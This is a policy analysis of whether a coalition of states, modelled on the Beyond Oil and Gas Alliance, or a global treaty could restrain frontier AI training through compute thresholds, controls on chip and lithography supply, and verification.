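BOGA's core members produce so little oil that withholding it has little effect on the rest of the world. A club to restrain frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them) could start with more power. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan train few or none of the leading models, but developers elsewhere depend on the chipmaking machines, chips and memory that their companies make. However, all four rely on the United States for trade, technology or defence, and most of the developers the club would want to restrain are American.

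### What would members stop?

A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to build a new model from data. The club would stop new runs above a stated size. People and companies could keep using existing models, just as drivers in BOGA countries can still buy petrol.

Members could define the level by computing or by capability. Computing is easier to check in advance, because an inspector can estimate a training run's total floating-point operations (FLOP) from the number of chips and the length of the run. Capability is closer to what people fear, such as a model that can help design a weapon, but nobody can test a model before it has been trained. A workable club would probably use computing to decide which runs need permission, and tests during training to decide which may continue.

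*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a level above which developers should need a licence. That is now low, since OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year, probably took more than ten times as much computing to train. A club that wanted to halt only the frontier would choose a much higher limit, then have to lower it over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing.

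The club would also have to decide which data centres to watch. Trager and colleagues would license those with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a Californian research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, proposes a far lower limit in its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any unmonitored facility could hold at most the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000.

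Simple arithmetic shows how far apart these limits are. In training, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at 40 per cent of its rated peak. A data centre with 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in:

*10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days*

Sixteen chips would need about five years. The lower limit would catch almost any serious attempt, but it would also bring inspectors into many university laboratories and small companies.

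### BOGA's tiers in AI terms

The table illustrates how BOGA's tiers could translate into AI commitments. The examples show what each state could offer, not what its government has said it would do.

| Tier | What BOGA asks | Illustrative AI commitment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | No new licences, and an end date for production | Permit no new training run above the agreed level, and set a date by which any such run already under way must stop | Costa Rica |
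| Associate | At least one partial step | At least one of these: license large runs; end public funding for them; make data centres report them; sell chips, memory or chipmaking machines only to buyers who accept checks | Netherlands, through export conditions; Kazakhstan, through rules for data centres |
| Friend | Working towards measures on supply | Working towards any of the steps above | South Korea |

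Costa Rica has no frontier developer, so it would give up little by joining, as Tuvalu did when it joined BOGA. The Dutch government already controls exports of the country's most advanced chipmaking machines and could attach a condition to each licence. Kazakhstan has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* (2026). It could write reporting rules before most of the valley is built. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need but also wants strong models of its own, so it might do no more than support the club's aim.

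Applying BOGA's membership criteria to AI would wrongly place Costa Rica above the Netherlands, although a Dutch export condition could affect almost every frontier developer and a Costa Rican ban would affect none. BOGA can rank governments by what they do at home because those governments have little power over production elsewhere. An AI club would have to make export controls a condition of core membership for any state that has something important to export.

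### Who controls which input?

The United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a February 2026 article from the European Council on Foreign Relations. They also released 73 of the 86 leading models of 2024. Other states have a larger part in supplying the hardware.

| Input | Where | Who supplies it | How soon a cut-off would slow training |
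|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, mostly | Slowly, since existing designs would remain usable |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC, almost all AI processors | Within months, as new chips stopped arriving |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Netherlands | ASML, the only maker | Over years, since factories would keep their machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Within months |
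| Materials and equipment | Japan | Several firms, including most makers of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical | Once factories used up their stocks |
| Large data centres | Kazakhstan and others outside the two leaders | Around 10 per cent of supercomputing capacity in all | Hardly at all, if developers could build elsewhere |

The last column is a rough judgement. The entries for chips, lithography and memory follow an article by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which campaigns for controls on these inputs and so has reason to emphasise how few suppliers exist. But Mint's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* (2026) also describes ASML as the only maker of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips.

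The main difference from BOGA is that a state with no frontier AI developer can still control something developers need. Denmark has nothing that Saudi Arabia needs to pump oil. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but if it withheld EUV machines, there would be no replacement until someone built one.

States have already used this power together. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and coordinated the controls with the Netherlands and Japan. Three governments were thus able to limit what China could buy. But the United States led that effort, and its own developers benefited. A club that tried to restrain American developers would have to manage without US leadership or persuade the US government to provide it.

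A European Union ban on exporting ASML's chipmaking machines, which cost about $400 million each, would also take time to work. Chipmakers would go on using the machines they have for as long as they could maintain them, and developers already own enough chips for many more training runs. The ban would do much more to limit the computing available several years from now than the computing available today. *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, an opinion article on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, argues that such a ban could halt AI progress, which overstates its immediate effect.

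### What would a club promise and threaten?

Published designs differ on which states should begin. Trager and colleagues would start with any group of like-minded states, a plan for middle powers would start without the United States or China, and the MIRI team's draft would start with those two countries.

| Design | First members | Commitments | Incentives | Penalties for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
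| Trager and colleagues | A small group of aligned states, open to others | License frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres | Access to members' markets, help with monitoring, shared safe technology | No AI-related exports to members; no advanced chips from them |
| Middle-power coalition | States with at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population | Stay within agreed limits on AI research and trade with outsiders | Protection from a race they cannot win; trade within the coalition | Export controls, then sanctions, embargoes and economic isolation |
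| MIRI Technical Governance Team | United States and China | Move chips to monitored sites; stop research towards superintelligence | Supervised computing, technical help, lower monitoring costs | Loss of chips and market access; sabotage of prohibited projects in extreme cases |

In the 2023 design, an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it specialised chips. Each member would apply these rules through its own trade law, so the organisation would not need to run a tariff system or punish anyone itself. Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

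Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, because doing so is unpopular, but here enforcement would happen automatically unless a member made the political effort to stop it. Leaving would be expensive, unlike New Zealand's exit from BOGA. But others might follow if an important market left, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few departures could set off a cascade.

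This is a looser restraint than BOGA's. A certified country could still permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP as long as developers met the standards, so the club would slow frontier AI only if the standards were strict. The club also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by moving it into its defence ministry.

The middle-power plan has a stricter aim. It seeks to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Its penalties wouldn't apply until enough states had joined, so that the first signatories wouldn't have to confront a superpower alone. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily pass the threshold of a fifth of world GDP, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, too few to pass the population threshold.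 They would pass it if India joined. The EU and India alone would narrowly pass both thresholds.

Those thresholds measure the coalition's economic weight, which matters for sanctions, but not its control of AI inputs. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML but leave out TSMC and South Korea's memory makers. The plan also lets members claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research. Middle powers seem very unlikely to use force against a nuclear-armed state, so in practice the coalition would depend on its economic penalties.

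The council in the MIRI team's draft agreement could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", probably including the Netherlands and Taiwan. Input suppliers would have a supporting role, because the club would already contain most of the developers. Haydn Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" also focuses on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a proposed non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips.

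BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported on a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where some participants wanted Canada to bring other middle powers together. Canada has prominent AI researchers and experience in building coalitions, including the coal alliance. But it controls none of the hardware bottlenecks in the table, so a coalition it led would have little influence on AI training elsewhere unless the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea joined.

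Some people also want the same middle powers to build frontier AI. ECFR wants the EU to start a club that would pool research and computing with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote a November 2025 blueprint which, according to the American research publication Aventine, argues that such a coalition could produce its own frontier models. The coalition's members might well insist on higher safety standards, but they would also become producers with investments to protect. They could find a limit on training as hard to accept as Norway finds a limit on oil.

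### Could Washington overrule the Dutch?

*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) disputes that ASML gives Europe leverage. ASML builds the light source for its EUV systems in San Diego, and the US Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control goods made abroad if they rely on American technology. ASML also sells almost everything in Asia and the United States, and less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe.

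The United States can therefore veto ASML's exports, but so can the Netherlands, because American rules that forbid some sales don't oblige the Dutch government to license others. If Washington responded to a Dutch refusal by withholding the light source, ASML would have no new machines to sell to anyone, including the factories that make chips for American companies. A club that wants to slow the supply of chips needs only one of the two governments to block exports.

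The stronger American threat is economic. Clubic's *Guerre des puces* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister went to Washington in June 2026 to oppose the MATCH Act, a bill that threatens ASML's sales in China. By November, ASML faced possible renewed pressure over those sales, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). Mint reports that some European officials and executives fear the United States wants ASML and related companies to move more of their business there. A Dutch embargo would give Washington a much stronger reason to demand that move, and the Netherlands would have less to withhold with each production line that left.

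Germany could strengthen the Dutch position. Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's machines and Trumpf the lasers, as Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* notes. If Germany controlled exports of those parts with the same aim, an American takeover of ASML's assembly work wouldn't be enough to restore the supply of machines.

### Would allies defy the United States?

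Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be reluctant to cut off supplies to American companies over a risk that the US government may not believe is real. Taiwan is the least likely to join, because its chip industry is one of the reasons other countries care what happens to it.

Forethought, a British research organisation, draws the opposite conclusion from middle powers' control of inputs. It advises them to help the United States build superintelligence first and to bargain for a share of the benefits, since the United States needs them to beat China. This would preserve their alliances, but it would also make them partners in the race the club is meant to restrain, and they could lose their bargaining power once the United States had won.

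Recent experience gives these states a reason to want more protection than loyalty offers. In June 2026, shortly after the American developer Anthropic announced wider access to its Mythos model for 15 partner countries, the US government told the company to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, according to the Washington think tank Brookings. Casteels puts the interruption at nearly three weeks. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) draws the lesson that American officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies at all.

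Allies with leverage may not use it to stop training. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, recommends that countries find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off, so that they keep their access to the best models. That aim conflicts with restraint, because a government that trades machines for access is helping developers to build the next model. Governments would use their leverage for the club only if they came to fear the next model more than they feared missing out on it.

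Many of these governments, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, have also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI. In July 2026 China launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan belongs to both. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft American letter that would make 35 partner countries choose a side. Washington might treat joining a separate club for restraint as disloyal, even if the club placed the same conditions on China.

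### Retaliation and replacement

A government that cut off an important input would have to expect a response. China has already used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to counter American tariffs, according to The Indian Express, and Washington could threaten tariffs in response to a cutoff. Either country could also offer one member of the club better terms to stop cooperating with the others. In The Straits Times, Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

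Under the middle-power plan, members would respond to this by publishing in advance what they would do at each breach and then acting together, which would make it harder to blame or buy off any single country. They could also agree on penalties for leaving. These measures might protect a medium-sized economy from a modest tariff, but they would be much less reassuring to a country that feared losing its military protection, since the other members could not replace the American armed forces.

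Controls also encourage the target to find another source. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own production (Bennett School at Cambridge, 2026). Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, warns that when everyone tries to use such bottlenecks, everyone becomes less secure. A club could reduce this danger by continuing to sell to any buyer that accepted checks on large training runs, because a buyer who can still get the product has less reason to spend billions on a substitute.

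### What about China?

American pressure has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the Netherlands has little left to withhold from China in leading-edge chipmaking. If the Dutch stopped exporting the machines to everyone, the new restriction would fall on TSMC and other suppliers of American developers, and China would gain time to catch up. This is probably the most serious objection to a club built on EUV machines, because American leaders would have good reason to see the club as helping China.

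The club could put conditions on sales to China as well as the United States, because ASML still sells China older machines. China accounted for a third of ASML's sales in 2025 and roughly a fifth in 2026, according to Lidovky.cz, and Chinese companies use the older machines to make fairly advanced chips at higher cost. But the United States wants ASML to cut these sales. If the Dutch gave in, they would lose much of their remaining influence over Chinese chipmaking before any club could use it.

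China is also working on replacements. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in China in 2025 and that the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Most experts think that date is unrealistic and say success could take a decade. According to Lidovky.cz, ASML needed more than 13 years to get from a working prototype to profitable production. China may move faster because it knows the technology works and can study existing machines. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government also suspects one of ASML's EUV machines has reached China. Even if one has, copying a machine is much harder than owning it.

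A club could therefore use lithography controls to restrain both countries for perhaps another five to ten years. Using that time to bring China into an agreement would be safer than relying on keeping it behind.

China's leaders might have their own reasons to accept limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption, made by opponents of a pause, that pausing must go against a state's own interest. A government has much less to gain from winning the race if it believes that even the winner could lose control of a superintelligent system. Game theory can show that a pause is possible under that belief, but not whether leaders in Beijing or Washington hold it. Opponents can point to Alibaba's chief executive, who has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

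### Could developers train somewhere else?

If the club banned large training runs on its members' territory, developers could rent data centres in a country with cheap electricity and no such rule, whereas an oil company cannot move an oil field. The MIRI team also worries that researchers could move, or work secretly with a laboratory outside the club, and that better algorithms could let outsiders do more with fewer chips.

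The team proposes that members sell advanced chips only to monitored sites, including those abroad, and forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The draft agreement's supporters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes monitoring more feasible than it would be in most industries. The agreement would also restrict what scientists can study and where they can work, a far greater intrusion than anything BOGA asks of oil engineers.

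The objection that developers would move abroad matters less for a club of middle powers, because the largest training runs already take place outside it. A ban on large runs in the Netherlands or South Korea would have little effect on developers in the United States and China, but conditions on the supply of chipmaking machines and memory chips, and on access to the European market, might affect them.

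### Where could a club start?

The coal alliance grew mainly among states that could join at little cost, and an AI club would face the same problem. Costa Rica could join at almost no cost, but it controls nothing that developers need. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, could make a difference, but it might put much more money at risk than Denmark did with its 2020 oil agreement. ASML's sales to China alone exceeded €10 billion in 2025, while Denmark's ministry expected the agreement to cost the state less than €2 billion over three decades. The comparison is only rough, because a company's sales are not the same as a state's lost revenue.

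A less demanding first commitment might bring in states that do have leverage. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan could make participation a condition of selling equipment to chipmakers. Chipmakers would lose few sales, and the US government might see some benefit, since it also wants to know where advanced chips go. Members could use the registry to see which companies were able to carry out a training run above the agreed level. They would need that information to enforce any later limit, though the registry itself wouldn't stop any training runs.

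## Would a treaty campaign restrain frontier AI better than a club?

A handful of governments could start a registry of AI chips. Treaty campaigners want an agreement that covers nearly every country, and many want it to ban the most advanced systems. If the United States and China both kept to such a treaty, it would restrain frontier AI far more than a club could, but neither has offered to negotiate one. A club could start without either country, but it could slow American and Chinese developers only by controlling what they buy and where they sell.

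### What do the campaigners want?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports going ahead. FLI has counted almost 65,000 signatures, including eight from Nobel laureates. Supporters range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The Statement does not set a limit on computing or name an inspector.

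A month earlier, other campaigners had launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI risks nobody should be allowed to take, and on how to enforce those limits.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is far more specific. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, so that developers could not get round the first limit that way. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

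The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. Approved runs could use only methods on an official list. The halt might last decades, until researchers had years of success making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. The team admits that governments lack the political will for this and suggests starting with transparency measures. No government is known to have endorsed the draft.

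Some legislators support the general idea. Members of the US Congress and the British parliament have proposed bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers have also urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to pursue an international agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive his bill in January 2027. It would suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

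### What have governments signed?

Governments have so far signed something much milder, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore setting up an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

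Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the leaders' call for oversight is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

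That choice helps explain who signed. Norway, Canada and the Netherlands have stayed out of BOGA but signed the AI call, which doesn't oblige them to give up anything. This fits the pattern in the coal alliance, where governments joined when they had little to give up.

The UN has moved slowly too. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks with credible independent oversight, according to El Balad's *جوتيريش يدعو إلى وضع إطار عالمي شامل لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Red Lines campaigners had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026.

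### Where do the United States and China stand?

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents and to continue talks on "super intelligence". The White House now uses that term for AI in general, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explained, so the talks are not specifically about the systems that campaigners want to ban.

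On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Even the incident channel requires new rules. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to keep racing.

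The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted closer coordination on safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

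Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. So the United States is willing to limit China's computing while relying on voluntary commitments at home, such as the White House accord of 29 September. Xi's language is closer to the campaigners', but he hasn't offered to limit the size of Chinese training runs either.

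### Would the leading developers take part?

BOGA has never recruited a large oil producer, and the supporters of the fossil fuel treaty together pump only about 1 per cent of the world's oil. If AI followed the same pattern, both a club and a treaty campaign would mostly attract governments with no frontier developers to restrain. The United States and China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, which is consistent with this.

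The comparison is less discouraging for a club, because some signatories control equipment that developers need. The Dutch and German leaders signed, and the Netherlands is home to ASML and Germany to the makers of its optics and lasers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not sign, so a club of the current signatories would have no control over memory or chip fabrication.

The AI industry is also more divided than the oil industry. On 28 July 2026 employees of the largest AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,300 had signed it by early August, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since argued for pacing AI progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have agreed with him.

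It is hard to imagine the heads of three rival oil companies doing the same. But wanting tools to slow down doesn't mean a company will slow down. As Berliner Zeitung explains, a company whose models fall behind loses customers, capital and staff, so none can stop alone. This is the best argument for a treaty, because only a rule that binds all the leading developers would remove the penalty for being careful.

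The treaty would need to extend well beyond the United States and China. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else had to, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The team expects most other states to follow if these two lead. BOGA recruited in the opposite order, and its failure to win over large producers is a reason to try starting with the leaders.

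### How soon could restraint begin?

BOGA took about two years to grow from 12 members to 24. The share of Anthropic's software written by AI rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent in less time, between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung. So a lot can change while an alliance doubles in size, though the figure covers only one company's code, and writing software is only part of building a model.

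Better algorithms create a more specific problem for any limit on computing. In the past, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, according to the MIRI team. If that continued, a limit that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to shrink to keep banning the same capability:

*limit after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ*

The table applies this to three delays. Its last column shows how long 16 H100 chips, the most the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would take to reach the limit at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

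| Delay | What took about this long | Limit needed, FLOP | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 2 years | BOGA's growth from 12 to 24 members | 1.1 × 10²³ | 200 days |
| 3 years | Talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 9 years | US–Soviet talks on the START nuclear arms treaty | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 hours |

The last row is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally, since the trend may not last nine years. But even the two-year delay would cut the time a project needs on a small, unmonitored cluster from years to less than seven months. This is why the MIRI team wants to restrict research into better algorithms as well as computing.

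A club would probably be quicker to start than a treaty campaign, but BOGA's speed overstates how quickly an AI club could form. Most of BOGA's core members had adopted their policies before they joined, so Denmark and Costa Rica could build the alliance largely from existing bans. No government is known to have banned large training runs, so the founders of an AI club would first have to persuade members to do so. The Dutch government could act fairly quickly through its existing export licences, but this would still take years to affect training.

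A treaty would take longer still. The campaign for a fossil fuel treaty has run for six years without getting a mandate to negotiate. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, neither a club nor a treaty would be fast enough at the pace of climate policy.

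A serious accident could make governments act sooner. They have already reacted to this summer's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models. The Finnish and Norwegian organisers cited that attack in their call. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues against waiting for another such warning.

### Could anyone check compliance?

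BOGA has no inspectors, but outsiders can see a new oil platform and find out who has permission to operate it. Nobody can see a training run by satellite, and the same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. An AI club that relied on public declarations, as BOGA does, would have almost no way to know whether its members kept their promises.

The MIRI team proposes verifying compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones, inspecting the sites that use them, and using interviews and whistleblowers to uncover banned research.

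This system would be much better at finding large violations than small ones. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a developer must ask for approval, in 18 days. Inspectors could easily miss a run of that size. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips, along with power and cooling, and a site that big is hard to hide.

A treaty has a clear advantage over a club in verification if both leading states accept inspectors. A club could keep records of the machines and chips its members sell, but it couldn't inspect a data centre in Texas or Guizhou without permission. Members could make inspection a condition of sale, and buyers might agree in order to get the equipment, but their governments might forbid it because inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets.

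### What would leaving cost?

New Zealand left BOGA without a penalty, and the alliance carried on much as before. An AI agreement would be harder to sustain after losing an important member. If the Netherlands dropped its export conditions, a club that relied on controlling lithography exports would lose most of its power. If the United States or China left a treaty, the other would have little reason to stay.

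The MIRI team's draft treaty is designed to discourage countries from leaving. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and they would deny outsiders the chips and the equipment to make them. This would deter most countries, but it would do much less to deter the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or China if it had learned to make its own.

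A departing state could also act quickly. A new gas field off New Zealand would take years to develop, but a government could use its existing AI chips the day it left. The team concedes that keeping existing chips and factories leaves little time to stop a country that breaks away. If members dismantled them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI in the meantime.

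How much it matters that some states stay out or leave depends on what the treaty is for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The MIRI team thinks that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, so it cannot accept that many failures. Someone who only wants more time for safety research could reasonably accept a few. BOGA can tolerate members leaving because each barrel of oil does only a little damage, but it isn't safe to assume the same of each AI system.

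### Who would accept the result as legitimate?

The fairness argument in BOGA is about who must give up an industry and who pays. Most countries have no frontier AI developer to give up, so they are more likely to worry about losing access to useful technology that richer countries already have. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, a pledge to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access.

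A club of chip suppliers could look like a few wealthy countries rationing computing for everyone else. The MIRI draft has a similar problem, even though it is meant to have global membership. The United States and China would start as the only members of its governing council, because a small council can change the rules quickly. Other states would have to accept inspections and research limits under rules that two rivals had written, or do without advanced chips.

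A UN institution would probably be easier for poorer countries to accept, but it might put off others. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, personally prefers a body within the UN. He left its form open because some governments distrust the UN, InfoCom reported.

Public opinion may favour restraint. A supporter commenting on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited a poll in which 64 per cent wanted developers to wait for proof of safety before building superhuman AI, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. But a poll about a distant danger doesn't show whether people would support a halt that caused them hardship. In BOGA's case, New Zealand's offshore ban lasted until voters elected a government that blamed it for gas shortages. An AI ban could similarly lose support if people blamed it for lost jobs or delayed medicines.

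### Should anyone try to restrain frontier AI?

Many people think both routes would do more harm than good. The MIRI team itself lists most of the drawbacks. Its agreement would delay useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets. Governments could also abuse the powers it would give them over chips and researchers.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the argument about lost benefits. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine, and a halt delayed it by ten years. The delay would lead to 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

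A supporter of the halt would say that this is a low bar, because the MIRI team cites many experts who put the risk from future AI at around 10 per cent. But the halt also has to reduce that risk. If careful developers stopped while a secret project continued, the halt could reduce the risk by almost nothing, or even increase it.

The fear of helping a rival has a similar weakness. Trump has said that whoever wins at AI wins. If the American lead is only about six months, that is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse an agreement that China must also obey and that American inspectors can check.

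The worry about government power is harder to answer. The MIRI team replies that superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the hands of whoever built it, perhaps fewer than ten people. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, governments would have acquired powers to monitor scientists for very little benefit, and might not give those powers up.

These objections apply most strongly to a long halt that members can't verify. They apply much less to a chip registry or mandatory incident reports, which would delay few useful products and help governments judge whether they needed anything stricter.

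### Can a club prepare the way for a treaty?

Van Asselt and Newell expected efforts to restrain fossil fuels to start with a club. The case for starting that way is stronger for AI, because an AI club could put pressure on the leading states from outside. Even FLI, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, wants countries to act without waiting for one another. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI developers, halt the most dangerous work and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. Any group of willing governments could begin to do this together.

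Only one government has clearly moved from BOGA's lower tiers to its core, so the founders of an AI club shouldn't expect governments that sign a mild declaration to accept strict limits later. They would do better to write the limits into the first agreement, even if those limits take effect only after enough suppliers join.

The club would also need a plan for moving to a treaty. Its members could promise to lift their export conditions for any country that accepted equivalent inspections under a wider agreement. American and Chinese developers would then have a reason to want the treaty, because it would restore their access to equipment and markets. The United States might still retaliate before a treaty was agreed, and its allies would have to decide whether restraining AI was worth that risk.

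The Finnish and Norwegian call could be a starting point. Its signatories want an institution that convenes states when AI crosses capability thresholds, but they haven't said what those thresholds are. The Dutch and German governments could propose a threshold now and state publicly what they would stop selling if a developer crossed it. They would find it easier to agree before a company with customers and investors in their own countries was about to cross it.
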